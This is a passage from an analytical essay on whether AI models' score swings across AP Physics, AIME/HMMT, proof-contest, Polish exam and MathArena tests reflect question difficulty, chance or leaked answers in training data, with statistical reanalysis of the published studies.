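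Equating could in principle compensate for easier passages by raising the cut scores, but it can't preserve the meaning of a grade if the exam stops testing a skill, such as reading difficult older prose. Moscatiello says the changes are most obvious in the humanities, so his evidence is little help in judging whether the physics questions became easier.

### Raw percentages in AI studies

Most AI studies report raw scores, which aren't adjusted for differences in difficulty between forms. In the worked example above, a model whose ability hadn't changed might score 85% on last year's form and 82% on this year's. The lower cut score would cancel this three-point difference for students, but in the model's results the year effect would look like a decline in ability.

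College Board says cut scores for different versions may differ "by a few points". If whole versions usually differ that little, ordinary differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain a swing of 20 points or more. Difficulty could matter more if researchers used only the free-response questions, since a handful of questions can vary more in difficulty than a whole exam. Some versions may also be much harder for models without being much harder for students.

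Converting a model's points to the 1–5 scale helps only if the researcher has the cut scores for that form. The score calculators OpenAI used for GPT-4 were older than the free-response questions, so the conversion may have been off by a few points. For Physics 1, using cut scores from before 2025 on a newer form would be a worse mistake, because both the exam and the standard have changed.

Reported pass rates are also a poor human baseline for models' scores. Students' pass rate on AP Physics 1 rose by 20 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, mainly because the cut scores changed, so the 2025 form could still have been harder. If several models did worse on the 2025 form, a researcher who took the higher pass rate as a sign of an easier exam might suspect that the models had memorized the 2024 answers. Students' average points on each free-response question, which College Board publishes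 without equating, are a better baseline, though they also depend on who took the exam.

Polish school-leaving exams offer a more direct comparison. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025), a test of language models on Polish exams, reports that students' average physics result fell from 44 in 2015 to 34 in 2020. The models' results also fell, from a peak of 71.84 in 2016 to 35.87 in 2019. Harder exams could explain both declines, but the models' results fell about 36 points in three years, while the students' fell 10 in five. Either the later exams were especially hard for models, or something other than difficulty contributed to their drop.

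## Four AI models on ten years of AP Physics exams

The AP Physics study by Paul and colleagues allows a closer comparison of models and students than the Polish exams do. The same four models answered ten years of questions within three months, so the models stayed roughly the same while the exams changed. Any swing in a model's scores must therefore come from the questions, leaked answers or chance.

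### How the test worked

The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They answered only the free-response questions from AP Physics 1 and AP Physics 2, which use algebra but no calculus. Physics 1 is mostly mechanics, while Physics 2 includes thermodynamics, optics, electromagnetism and modern physics. Before the 2025 redesign, the free-response section had five questions worth 45 points in Physics 1 and four questions worth 44 points in Physics 2. Each course now has four, worth 40 points.

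A research assistant who had taken two semesters of college physics entered the questions through the companies' ordinary websites, using the same prompt for each one. The prompt was to answer as a high-school student would in the exam, using only the information in the question and showing each step. If a question required a graph or diagram, the model had to describe it in words, including the axes, shape and key points.

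Three physicists from different US institutions then scored each response using the official guidelines, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They measured the graders' agreement with two statistics, both of which equal 1 when agreement is perfect. The intraclass correlation falls whenever graders give different scores, even if one grader is just consistently stricter. Cronbach's alpha is not affected by consistent strictness and falls only when graders disagree about which exams went better.

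In Physics 1, the intraclass correlation was above 0.9 for all four models. In Physics 2, it ranged from 0.589 for DeepSeek to 0.896 for ChatGPT. The intraclass correlation compares the graders' disagreement with the variation in the scores themselves, so it can be low when the scores vary little, as DeepSeek's Physics 2 scores did from year to year. This is a simpler explanation than the one Paul and colleagues suggest, which is that the open-ended Physics 2 questions were harder to grade.

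The published figures support this. Combining the two statistics with the spread of each model's scores gives an estimated standard deviation in grader strictness of 4 to 5 points for every model in both courses. Because the same people graded everything, these differences largely cancel when comparing models or years. The remaining grading noise of one to two points per exam is far too small to explain a 20-point swing, but it can reverse the order of two models with close scores.

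### Highs and lows that the models shared

All four models did well on average, but their scores moved a lot between exam years.

| | Physics 1: mean | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest | Physics 2: mean | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86.6% | 10.5 | 73.0–97.8 | 82.5% | 10.4 | 70.0–97.7 |
| Gemini | 88.9% | 10.9 | 72.6–100 | 91.2% | 5.7 | 83.2–99.3 |
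| Claude | 91.7% | 8.9 | 71.9–100 | 84.1% | 6.3 | 73.1–92.9 |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 10.6 | 72.0–100 | 92.0% | 4.3 | 84.1–97.8 |

In Physics 1, the models' scores often rose and fell together. All four models scored between 97.8% and 100% on the 2021 exam but between 72.0% and 79.3% on the 2022 exam, a drop of at least 18 percentage points for each. Scores were similarly low on the 2017 exam, ranging from 71.9% to 76.4%.

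The 2025 exam was different because DeepSeek scored 97.7% and ChatGPT 73.0%, a gap of almost 25 points. Difficult questions alone can't explain that difference, since DeepSeek's score was nearly perfect.

Chance in the choice of questions could produce swings this large. Physics 1 scores averaged about 89%. If the 45 points on an exam were independent, the standard error from the choice of questions would be 4.7 percentage points. But the exam has only five questions, worth about nine points each. If points within a question have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 10.4 percentage points, close to the standard deviations in the table. The best and worst of ten such exams would differ by about 32 percentage points on average, and the models' actual ranges were 25 to 28. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but the calculation shows how much scores on a five-question section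 can vary. Since the models' scores rose and fell together in 2017, 2021 and 2022, most of the chance variation in those years must have come from questions that were easy or hard for all of them.

The scoring rules limit the points lost to a single mistake. In its notes for the 2017 exam, College Board tells graders to avoid penalizing an error twice, so a student who carries a wrong number into a later part can usually still earn full credit there. Misreading a diagram can lose more points. On the 2021 Physics 2 exam, all four models read the wrong pressures and volumes from a graph, then got the temperatures wrong and predicted the wrong direction of heat flow.

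### Ranking the models within each year

Paul and colleagues used the Friedman test to check whether some models were consistently better than others. The test ranks the models from 1 to 4 within each exam year and averages each model's ranks over the ten years. If no model were consistently better, every average should be close to 2.5. The test statistic, χ², grows as the averages move away from 2.5.

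For Physics 1, χ² was 5.46 (p = 0.141), meaning that models with no consistent order would produce differences at least this large about 14% of the time. For Physics 2, χ² was 15.96 (p = 0.0012), so chance is a poor explanation for the models' order.

Kendall's W puts the same result on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the models finish in the same order every year and 0 if their average ranks are all equal. With m exam years and k models, the formula is:

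W = χ² / (m × (k − 1))

Ten years and four models give 5.46/30 = 0.182 for Physics 1 and 15.96/30 = 0.532 for Physics 2.

W is calculated from the models' rankings within each year, so a hard exam that lowers every model's score by 20 points doesn't change it. W could be 1 even if every score swung by 28 points, or close to 0 even if no score ever moved by more than a point. Physics 1 had both large swings and an unstable order. In Physics 2, ChatGPT's scores also had a 28-point range, but the order of the models was fairly stable.

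Ranks also don't show how far apart the models were. On the 2021 Physics 1 exam, the lowest score was 97.8%, which corresponds to 44 points out of 45, and one point separated the best model from the worst. In 2025 the gap was almost ten points out of 40, but the two years count equally toward W.

This makes the low W for Physics 1 hard to interpret. Paul and colleagues suggest that the models have different strengths, so their ranking depends on what each exam tests. The 2025 results fit that idea. But small random errors would also often reorder models of nearly equal ability, and the four Physics 1 averages lie within about five points of each other. Claude had the highest average but ranked first in only three years, compared with five for Gemini, and came last in 2017.

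In Physics 2, Gemini and DeepSeek average above 91%, while ChatGPT and Claude average below 85%. The gap is wider on the 2024 exam, where Gemini scored 99.3%, DeepSeek 91.6%, Claude 73.1% and ChatGPT 70.0%. The higher W mostly reflects the gap between the two pairs, so it is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek is better than Gemini.

The researchers also compared the models' Physics 2 scores in pairs, testing the year-by-year differences. After correcting for the six comparisons, they found that Gemini and DeepSeek both scored significantly higher than Claude, by 7.0 and 7.9 points (p = 0.023 for each). Those two models led ChatGPT by more, 8.7 and 9.5 points, but these differences were not significant (p = 0.117 and 0.082). ChatGPT's scores varied so much that ten exams were too few to be confident about the larger gaps.

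### How many exams a stable ranking would take

Paul and colleagues read W as the share of the variation in ranks that comes from consistent differences between models, which would be 18% in Physics 1 and 53% in Physics 2. This is slightly too generous. Even if the order were completely random each year, W would average 1/m, or 0.10 for ten years. The average rank correlation between two exam years, r, removes this chance agreement:

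r = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

For Physics 1, r = (1.82 − 1)/9 = 0.09, so the order of the models in one year barely predicts their order in another. For Physics 2, r = (5.32 − 1)/9 = 0.48.

Averaging over several years makes a ranking more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in educational testing, estimates the reliability of a ranking based on m exams:

reliability = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

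The result is roughly the expected correlation between this ranking and one based on another m exams of the same kind. Solving the formula for m gives the number of exams needed to reach a chosen reliability. Many testing specialists treat a reliability of 0.8 as adequate.

| | Physics 1 | Physics 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W over ten years | 0.182 | 0.532 |
| Average rank correlation between two years | 0.09 | 0.48 |
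| Reliability of the ten-year ranking | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Exams needed for a reliability of 0.8 | about 40 | 5 |

College Board gave the first Physics 1 exam in 2015, so an evaluator using one form a year would not have forty until the 2050s. Five Physics 2 exams would be enough, but most published comparisons use only one or two forms.

These numbers are rough because they come from only four models. A common 95% interval for reliability, which treats ranks like ordinary scores, runs from below zero to 0.96 for Physics 1 and from 0.64 to 0.99 for Physics 2. The number of exams needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 is even less certain. For Physics 1, it would be 76 if the true correlation between years were 0.05 and 16 if it were 0.20.

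The figures also depend on which models the researchers chose. Adding a model that came last every year would raise W and reduce the number of exams needed, but it would not make it easier to choose between Claude and Gemini. If the Physics 1 models are equally good, no number of exams will produce a stable order, and it hardly matters which one a user picks.

### Students on the same questions

For comparison, the table below shows students' scores on the same exams. Each score is the sum of their average points on all the free-response questions, divided by the points possible.

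The figures for 2015 to 2017 come from reports by Peter Sheldon, who led the grading in those years, including *Student Performance Q&A* (2015). The Physics 1 figure for 2018 comes from Shannon Willoughby's *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (2018), and the one for 2024 comes from Utter. For Physics 1 in 2021, the *AP Physics 1 Score Guide & Score Calculator* from the test-preparation company UWorld lists the average for each question. The rest come from College Board's annual statistics, such as *AP Physics 1 Scoring Statistics 2019 Free-Response Questions* (2019).

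| Exam year | Physics 1 students | Physics 2 students |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 38.2% |
| 2016 | 32.1% | 32.7% |
| 2017 | – | 46.9% |
| 2018 | 36.0% | 46.3% |
| 2019 | 40.5% | – |
| 2021 | 40.6% | – |
| 2022 | – | 43.3% |
| 2024 | 52.5% | – |
| 2025 | 51.0% | 65.2% |

The models scored far above the average student. Their lowest score in any year, ChatGPT's 70.0% on the 2024 Physics 2 exam, was higher than any student average in the table.

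Students' results give little sign that the 2021 Physics 1 exam was unusually easy. They earned 40.6% of the points, practically the same as in 2019, while every model came within about a point of a perfect score. The pandemic complicates the comparison, as 137,229 students took the exam, about a fifth fewer than in 2018, according to College Board's *AP Physics 1 Student Score Distributions* (2021). College Board's *AP Physics 1 Exam* (2021) reports that 31% of students earned a 1, up from 26% in 2019. Because these final scores are equated, they suggest that the 2021 students were somewhat weaker. If so, the form was a little easier than the raw averages imply. But the share of students scoring 3 or higher fell by only about three percentage points, so it is unlikely that an exceptionally weak group masked an exceptionally easy form.

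The content of the 2021 exam offers a better clue. Students did worst on Question 1, where they averaged 1.59 points out of 7 and about 3% got full marks. Its first part asks for a formula for how far a bicycle travels after leaving a ramp. According to College Board's scoring guidelines, students had to find the bicycle's speed from conservation of energy, work out its time in the air and combine the two using only the symbols in the question. Paul and colleagues found the models most reliable at this kind of algebra, so Question 1 may have been among the easiest for them.

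The opposite can happen too. A question on the 2018 exam showed a wave traveling along a rope, with a dot painted at the wave's lowest point, and asked students to draw arrows for the dot's velocity and acceleration. All four models got the direction of the acceleration wrong. Willoughby reports that students generally did better on acceleration than on velocity, although many seem to have drawn arrows more or less at random and happened to be right.

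Students earned about ten percentage points more on the 2025 Physics 1 exam than on the 2021 exam, while ChatGPT fell from 97.8% to 73.0%. The redesign makes this comparison less exact, but using students' points to correct for difficulty would still make ChatGPT's 2025 performance look even worse than its raw score does.

For Physics 2, the students' results fit ChatGPT's much better. The 2016 exam had the lowest student average in the table, and ChatGPT scored only 70.2% on it. The highest student average was 65.2% in 2025, based on averages in College Board's *AP Physics 2 Scoring Statistics 2025 Free-Response Questions* (2025), and ChatGPT also had its best year then, at 97.7%. At least one 2016 question was hard for both students and models. It showed a map of the electric potential around two charged spheres, and all four models got the signs of the charges wrong. Students averaged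 3.44 points out of 12 on it, according to Sheldon. But Gemini and DeepSeek scored at least 83% in every Physics 2 year, so the 2016 exam can't have lowered their scores nearly as much as it lowered ChatGPT's.

Students' averages also depend on who takes the course. Physics 2 has far fewer students (24,322 in 2025, according to Utter), and they are a more selective group, so a higher average in Physics 2 doesn't mean that its questions are easier. Comparisons within one course are safer, though still imperfect. From 2018 to 2024, Physics 1 students' raw average rose by about 17 points, while the equated pass rate rose by only about seven. The later free-response questions were probably easier, or teachers had become better at preparing students for them.

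The table has no student averages for Physics 1 in 2017 and 2022, the two years in which all the models did badly. Students' results would be most useful for those years, because they would help show whether the questions were hard for everyone or mainly for AI models.

### Old answers and a new exam

Paul and colleagues did not test for contamination, but their results allow a rough check. The 2017 Physics 1 exam should be among the easiest for a model to have learned from the internet. Jacobs Physics' *2017 AP Physics 1 solutions* (2017), a post by a physics teacher, shows that College Board had put the questions online by that May. College Board also published the scoring guidelines and sample student answers, with explanations of their scores. Flipping Physics' *2017 #3 Free Response Question* is an 11-minute video that works through one of the problems.

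Despite all this, the models scored only 72% to 76% on that exam. Several responses wrongly stated that two blocks sliding down differently shaped ramps of the same height would reach the floor at the same time, although the correct answer had been public for years. The models clearly had not memorized the whole exam. Leaked answers may still have added a few points, since nobody knows what the models would have scored without them. But the 2021 and 2022 exams were also public well before the models were tested, and the models did very well on one and badly on the other, so how long an exam had been public is a poor predictor of their scores.

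The 2025 exam is the least likely to have been in the models' training data. Students took it in May 2025, and DeepSeek R1 came out that January, so its original version can't have trained on the exam. The other three models came out between April and June, which left little or no time to include it. But companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, and Paul and colleagues give no training cutoffs.

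If leaked answers had raised the older scores, the models should have done worse in 2025. In Physics 1, ChatGPT's score fell 15 points, from an average of 88.1% on the other nine exams to 73.0% on the 2025 exam, while DeepSeek's rose from 88.8% to 97.7%. The difference-in-differences is 24 points, which on its own might look like evidence that ChatGPT was contaminated.

Physics 2 shows the opposite result. ChatGPT averaged 80.8% on the other nine exams and 97.7% in 2025, a gain of 17 points. DeepSeek can't have gained more than about six, because its best Physics 2 score in any year was 97.8%, so ChatGPT improved by at least ten points more. Leaked answers could explain both results only if ChatGPT had learned the old answers for Physics 1 but not for Physics 2, even though College Board publishes both in the same way. Luck in the choice of questions is a more likely explanation, especially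 since each 2025 exam had only four.

### Single runs, web search and diagrams

Paul and colleagues describe giving each question to each model but don't mention repeating any. The scores therefore probably come from one answer per question, and some of the changes between years may be run-to-run noise. This matters most for the ranking of the models, because noise can change their order even when they all find an exam equally hard. Giving ChatGPT and DeepSeek the 2025 Physics 1 exam several more times would show whether their 25-point gap came partly from one bad run and one good one.

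The models may also have been able to search the web. The researchers used the models' public websites and don't say whether web search was turned off. The official guidelines for the 2025 exam were already available by then, since the graders used them. The prompt told the models to use only the information in the question, but this didn't make searching impossible. A model that searched for the answers could have done well on the 2025 exam without having trained on it.

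Diagrams may explain some of the bad years. The models often misread positions, circuits and graphs, and confused the directions of forces and magnetic fields. They also had to describe in words what students would draw. One of the 12 points for a question on the 2017 Physics 1 exam is for drawing the setup of an experiment on friction. On a 2022 question about a mass on a spring, the models correctly stated how the frequency would change but left out required features of the graph, such as the unchanged amplitude. Some of the lost points may reflect this unusual format more than the models' understanding of physics.

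The number of graphs alone is not a good explanation, though. A reader commenting on Jacobs Physics' *2021 AP Physics 1 exam solutions* (2021) wrote that all five questions required students to produce a graph. If that is right, and it is only a blog comment, the models had their best year on an exam with many graphs. The type of graph may matter more than the number.

Paul and colleagues conclude that the swings are not random because the low-scoring exams accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors they analyzed. That doesn't follow, because low-scoring exams have more errors by definition. A better test would be to count the diagrams and graphs on each exam before looking at the scores, or to give the models the same questions with every figure described in words.

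The paper also has some small inconsistencies. ChatGPT's score on the 2025 Physics 2 exam is 97.7% in the text but 100% in a caption. According to another caption, every model held every rank several times in Physics 1, but according to the text, ChatGPT never came first. A note under the pairwise comparisons lists only Gemini's lead over Claude as significant, while the table also lists DeepSeek's. None of these affects the averages or the Friedman tests, and the reported values of W match the test statistics.

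## Old exams compared with new ones

The AP Physics study had only one exam year that the four models had probably not seen in training. A better test for leaked answers uses several exam forms from before a model's training cutoff and several from after it, and compares the model's change in score with the change among people who took the same forms.

This is the difference-in-differences calculation with people in place of the second model. It works only if the people and the model answered the same questions, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

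### AIME and HMMT scores against contestants' scores

Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 forms of two mathematics contests, the AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Their percentile line predicts a model's 2024 score from its 2025 score. If contestants at the 95th percentile solved 60% of the problems in 2025 and 70% in 2024, a model that scored 60% in 2025 should have scored about 70% in 2024. If it scored 85%, the excess is 15 points.

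Percentiles are more useful here than the contestants' average because difficulty can change unevenly. If a new exam has easier opening problems and harder final ones, the average contestant may do better while the strongest contestants, who are closer to most current models in ability, do worse.

Most models scored 10% to 20% higher than expected on the 2024 AIME, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored nearly 60% higher. On HMMT the margin was much smaller. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated most models' 2024 AIME scores, and they suggest that HMMT was less affected because it is less well known.

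It is unclear whether these margins are percentage points or percentages of the expected score. QwQ scored 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. If the two years were about equally hard, an excess of 60 percentage points would put its 2024 score at about 93%, a remarkable result for a model that solved 18.3% of the HMMT problems in 2025. An excess of 60 percent would put it at about 53%. With 30 problems a year, the 60-point gap would be about six standard errors and the 20-point gap less than two.

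On either reading, QwQ's margin is about three times the top of the usual range. All the models answered the same problems, so an easy 2024 exam can't explain why one gained so much more than the rest. The cause must be specific to QwQ, such as training on the answers, selecting the version that did best on that exam, or luck with those problems. If the margin is close to 60 points, luck is a very poor explanation, and QwQ's score is better evidence of contamination than the smaller excess that most models share.

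### Many models, few problems

Finding this excess in so many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 30 problems from 2024 and the same 30 from 2025. If the 2024 problems happened to suit AI models without being easier for people, nearly every model would end up above the line.

Suppose fifty models each score around 80%, and the results of any two on the same items have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging all fifty then reduces the noise only about as much as averaging two independent models would. The standard error of the change between years is 10.3 points for one model and 7.4 for the average of all fifty, so a shared excess of 15 points is about two standard errors. The evidence may be somewhat stronger than this, because people and models find many of the same problems hard, and the percentile line therefore removes some of the luck.

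The mix of topics could explain part of the excess. Across four 2025 contests, the models that Balunovic and colleagues tested averaged 69% on number theory and 49% on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. The 2025 AIME had nine combinatorics problems. Replacing all nine with number theory would raise the average by about six points, so even that extreme change would not account for 15 points. Subtler features of the problems could still matter, such as whether a solver can use a long calculation in place of an insight.

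The small gap on HMMT rules out some other explanations. If models had generally become worse at new contest problems, or contestants had generally improved, HMMT should show a similar excess. But HMMT uses different problems from AIME, so the gap is little evidence of whether the 2024 AIME problems happened to suit AI.

Other weaknesses of the comparison could hide contamination. Many of the models came out after February 2025 and could have trained on the answers to both AIME years, which would shrink the gap. The MathArena leaderboard marks such models with a warning. The line is also least reliable for the best models. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME, while the top 1% of contestants scored 84.4%, so GPT-5's expected score depends on very few people and leaves the model little room to exceed it.

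Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to check whether similar versions of the 2025 problems were already online. They found matches for eight of the 30 AIME problems but only one HMMT problem. For example, someone on the question site Quora had already asked the core of the first AIME problem, which is to find the number bases b in which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Most of the eight were among the easier problems, so the models would probably have solved them anyway. If the online versions did help, the 2025 scores were inflated too, and the gap between the years understates the effect of leaked answers on the 2024 scores.

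A model can gain ten points from leaked answers and still be very good at mathematics. o3 Mini, which came out before the 2025 AIME, solved 86.7% of it at its highest reasoning setting. Balunovic and colleagues, who found the contamination, also write that reasoning models' results on older contests carry over well to newer ones.

### Proofs before and after the cutoff

AIME and HMMT problems have short final answers, which are easy to memorize. A written proof is harder to reproduce from memory, and graders can give partial credit for it. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 145 problems from six proof contests held between 2022 and 2025. Three models wrote a proof for each problem, and experts scored the proofs from 0 to 7. Two experts independently graded 41% of the proofs and were within one point of each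 other 87.5% of the time.

ProofBench, a data set created mainly to develop an automatic grader, can also be used to compare scores on older and newer problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a training cutoff of January 1, 2025, averaged 2.73 points on the older problems and 1.72 on the newer ones, a gap of 1.01 points, or 14.4% of the scale. OpenAI's o3 and an updated version of DeepSeek R1, both with cutoffs in mid-2024, had smaller gaps of 0.44 and 0.40 points.

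The results behind these averages differ widely between contests. In the table, a positive number means the model did better on problems from before its cutoff.

| Contest | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific olympiad | −0.93 | −0.53 | +0.93 |
| European Girls' olympiad | −1.46 | +2.12 | +0.91 |
| International olympiad | +1.25 | +0.72 | +0.75 |
| Putnam (US and Canadian undergraduates) | +0.33 | – | −0.79 |
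| US team selection tests | +0.42 | +0.92 | −0.42 |
| USA olympiad | −0.28 | +0.44 | +1.11 |
| All problems, as reported | +0.44 | +1.01 | +0.40 |
| Same mix of contests before and after | +0.17 | +0.78 | +0.29 |

The last row corrects for a change in the mix of contests by weighting each contest's gap by its number of new problems. The models did best on the Putnam, but ProofBench has no Putnam problems from 2025, so all 36 Putnam problems are in Gemini's older group and raise that group's average. With the same mix of contests in both groups, Gemini's gap shrinks to 0.78 points and o3's to 0.17.

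More than half of Gemini's remaining gap comes from the six problems of the 2025 European Girls' olympiad, and without them the gap would be 0.43 points. Gemini averaged 1.0 point on these problems, its worst result in any contest and year, while o3 averaged 5.2, its best. The exam took place after all three training cutoffs, so leaked answers can't explain that difference.

Ma and colleagues treat any gap above one point as a sign of strong contamination. They attribute Gemini's large gap to its late cutoff, which left only 29 new problems. But a small number of new problems makes the estimate less precise, not larger. If scores on single problems have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is plausible when many proofs earn 0 and some earn 7, the standard error of Gemini's gap is about half a point. The reported gap is then two standard errors, and the gap is one and a half when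 the old and new problems come from the same mix of contests.

The International olympiad is the only contest where all three models did worse on new problems. But their scores there fell every year from 2022 to 2025, even between years before a model's cutoff. Gemini, for example, averaged 2.5, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.5 points. Either contamination, if solutions to older problems had spread further online, or a run of harder exams could produce this decline. Contestants' marks on the same problems could help separate the two explanations, but the ProofBench analysis doesn't use them.

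### Polish students and models on different questions

Far more people take national exams than mathematics contests. *LLMzSzŁ* compares students' average results on Polish school exams with those of four models: Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 70B, the Polish model Bielik 11B and the small Gemma 7B. The table gives the student and model averages for the first and last exam year in each subject. The correlations, calculated from the published yearly averages, indicate whether students and models did well in the same years.

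| Exam | Years | Students | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior high mathematics | 2015–2019 | 48 → 43 | 36 → 30 | 0.18 |
| High school physics | 2015–2020 | 44 → 34 | 53 → 43 | 0.09 |
| High school mathematics | 2015–2023 | 41 → 17 | 35 → 36 | 0.10 |
| High school biology | 2015–2023 | 43 → 26 | 48 → 77 | −0.78 |

The physics results look similar only if one compares the first and last years. Students scored 42% in 2019, their second-best result of the six years, although *LLMzSzŁ* reports that the models' lowest average, also in 2019, coincided with lower student performance. In biology, the models tended to do best in years when students did worst.

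The students' averages cover the whole exam, including written answers, while the models answered only multiple-choice questions that needed no pictures. *LLMzSzŁ* suggests that the written biology questions may have become harder, which would lower the students' scores but not the models'. In mathematics, the models' scores had little room to fall. Gemma averaged 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, and the average for all four models stayed below 39%.

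Averages also hide how little the models agreed. Across the five junior high exams, the correlation between model and student scores was 0.93 for Mistral and −0.70 for Gemma. On the 2015 biology exam, Llama scored 95% and Bielik 4%. *LLMzSzŁ* proposes that exam boards could use models to check a test's difficulty before giving it to students, but these results suggest that whether the test looked easy or hard could depend on the model chosen.

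The study can't test for contamination directly, because all the exams were at least several months older than the models. But it does show a problem with using published student averages to correct for difficulty. Subtracting the students' change in biology would turn the models' 29-point gain into an apparent gain of 46 points, even though the two groups answered different questions.

### History papers near the maximum

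Students and models took the same Polish history exams. *Lost in Historical Time?* reports an average of 44.1% for students from 2023 to 2025, while the two best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored above 96%. The 2023 exam had been online the longest, yet scores differed only modestly between years. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because scores near the maximum leave little room for differences between years.

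Individual questions are more informative when total scores are this high. The three hardest for the models came from the 2024 and 2025 papers. Contamination of the 2023 paper could explain this, but a shared type of difficulty explains it at least as well, and three questions out of 112 are weak evidence. One of the three asked which of several documents was written first. Grok 4 and both Gemini models got full marks on it in every attempt, while most of the others got none.

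As with the 2017 AP Physics exam, the official answers to these questions were public, so the models that kept getting the questions wrong had clearly not memorized whole papers.

### Exposure estimates for Polish medical exams

An evaluator can test whether a model recognizes exam questions instead of inferring exposure from its scores. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, asked six models to tell the original wording of an exam question from several altered versions. They used 200 questions per year from the spring 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams for medical and dental graduates. A model that had trained on the 2015 questions should recognize them more often than the 2026 questions, which were too new to have been in its training data.

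The estimated share of contaminated questions hardly differed between the 2015 and 2026 exams. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 17.5% to 18% for 2015 and 13.5% to 18% for 2026. For Qwen3.5 35B, it was 8.6% to 9.5% for 2015 and slightly higher for 2026.

Lasik and colleagues interpret these results as limited contamination, but the 2026 figures suggest a simpler explanation. If the 2026 questions were really new, with none reused from older exams, the quiz gives estimates of 10% or more even when the true figure is zero. In that case, similar estimates for 2015 are no evidence that the models had seen the older questions, though a more sensitive test might still find some exposure.

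Lasik and colleagues searched the web for 194 questions from the autumn 2023 exam for medical graduates and looked at the best-matching page for each. An AI model judged that 169 of these pages contained the same question, but only 36 also contained the correct answer. Many of the others were paid study sites that showed the question and hid the answer. For the specialist exams, Lasik and colleagues found no page with both a question and its correct answer. A search for question text alone would therefore have greatly overstated how many answers a model could have learned.

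The same study also found that a different prompt and answer format can change scores greatly even when the questions stay the same. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, averaged 16.8% with an earlier study's setup and 55.8% with a new one. The new setup also raised PLLuM 70B, a Polish model, from 39.4% to 57.1%, putting it ahead of another Polish model, Bielik 11B, which stayed at about 55%. Anyone comparing old published scores with new results from a different setup could easily mistake such a change for contamination or a harder exam.

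### New questions every month

By 2026, new exams had become a good check on claims that models only repeat old answers. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in March 2026. GPT-5.4, released that month, earned 95.2% for its proofs. No model released before the 2025 olympiad had reached 5% on that year's exam. But checking whether a model's scores on older exams were inflated requires its results on both old and new ones.

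MathArena's monthly ArXivMath editions allow that comparison for research mathematics. GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts of recent papers, rejects about 95% of them and writes questions with a single final answer from the rest. After an automated check, a person reviews each question. An edition costs about $100 in model use and takes a day of human work. The tested models can run calculations but have no internet access, which avoids the uncertainty about web search in the AP Physics study. MathArena retires each edition after three months.

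Dekoninck and colleagues report that models perform "almost always very consistent[ly]" on exam editions from before and after the models' release. They take this as a sign that frequent replacement limits contamination. This is encouraging, but they give no figure for how consistent the scores are, and editions of about fifty questions are too short to reveal small effects. For a model that scores 90%, the 95% margin on the difference between two such editions is about 12 points, so leaked answers could add five points to one score without being detected.

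Leaks also work differently in ArXivMath. A contest problem and its answer usually become public together, but an ArXivMath answer appears in a paper before anyone has written the question. A model trained on that paper would have to connect the result to a question that was not in its training data, so its advantage might be smaller than with a published answer key.

Comparisons are reliable only between editions made in the same way. In August 2026, MathArena began to favor questions that recent papers had just resolved, to make the test harder, and also gave the models tools for calculation. A change in scores between June and August could reflect either decision. People don't take these questions as an exam, so the only available check on difficulty is how other models did.

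### Kimi's 18-point fall

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest exception among the models whose monthly scores Dekoninck and colleagues list. Its score barely changed from August (64.9%) to September, then fell sharply in October. All three editions followed the new method.

| Model | September | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 90.4% | −1.1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 79.8% | −2.3 |
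| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 83.0% | −4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 45.3% | 38.3% | −7.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 45.7% | −18.5 |

Every model scored lower in October, so the questions were probably a little harder. That can't explain all of Kimi's drop, because its odds of solving a question fell by more than half. The same change in odds would have lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score to about 84% and DeepSeek's to 28%, and both scored much higher.

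Luck could account for much of the rest. The published percentages are consistent with 53 questions in September and 47 in October, so the standard error of Kimi's change is about 9.8 points. The fall is therefore 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Including August raises it to 2.2. But Kimi stands out only because it had the largest fall of five models. If luck affected each model independently, at least one of the five would change by 1.9 standard errors or more about a quarter of the time.

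DeepSeek is the best comparison because its scores are closest to Kimi's. Kimi fell 11.5 points further than DeepSeek. If the two models' results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of that difference is again about 9.8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Leaked answers could explain the fall only if Kimi's training data included the papers behind the August and September questions but not those behind the October ones. This can be checked against MathArena's second monthly test, BrokenArXiv, in which models are told to prove false claims based on recent papers and get the most points for recognizing that a claim is false. A model that had trained on the September papers should have had an advantage there too, and lost it in October. Kimi's score did fall, from 63.5% to 58.0%, but Gemini's fell by almost ten points. Kimi's drop on ArXivMath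 therefore looks more like the result of an unlucky set of questions than the loss of leaked answers. The November edition would be a better test of this than more runs on the October questions.

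## Experiments with planted answers and newly written tests

A swing in scores between exam years, or between monthly editions of a test, can have several causes that are hard to tell apart. Researchers can separate them with experiments, either by adding a test's answers to the training data or by writing a new test to match an old one.

### Planting questions in the training data

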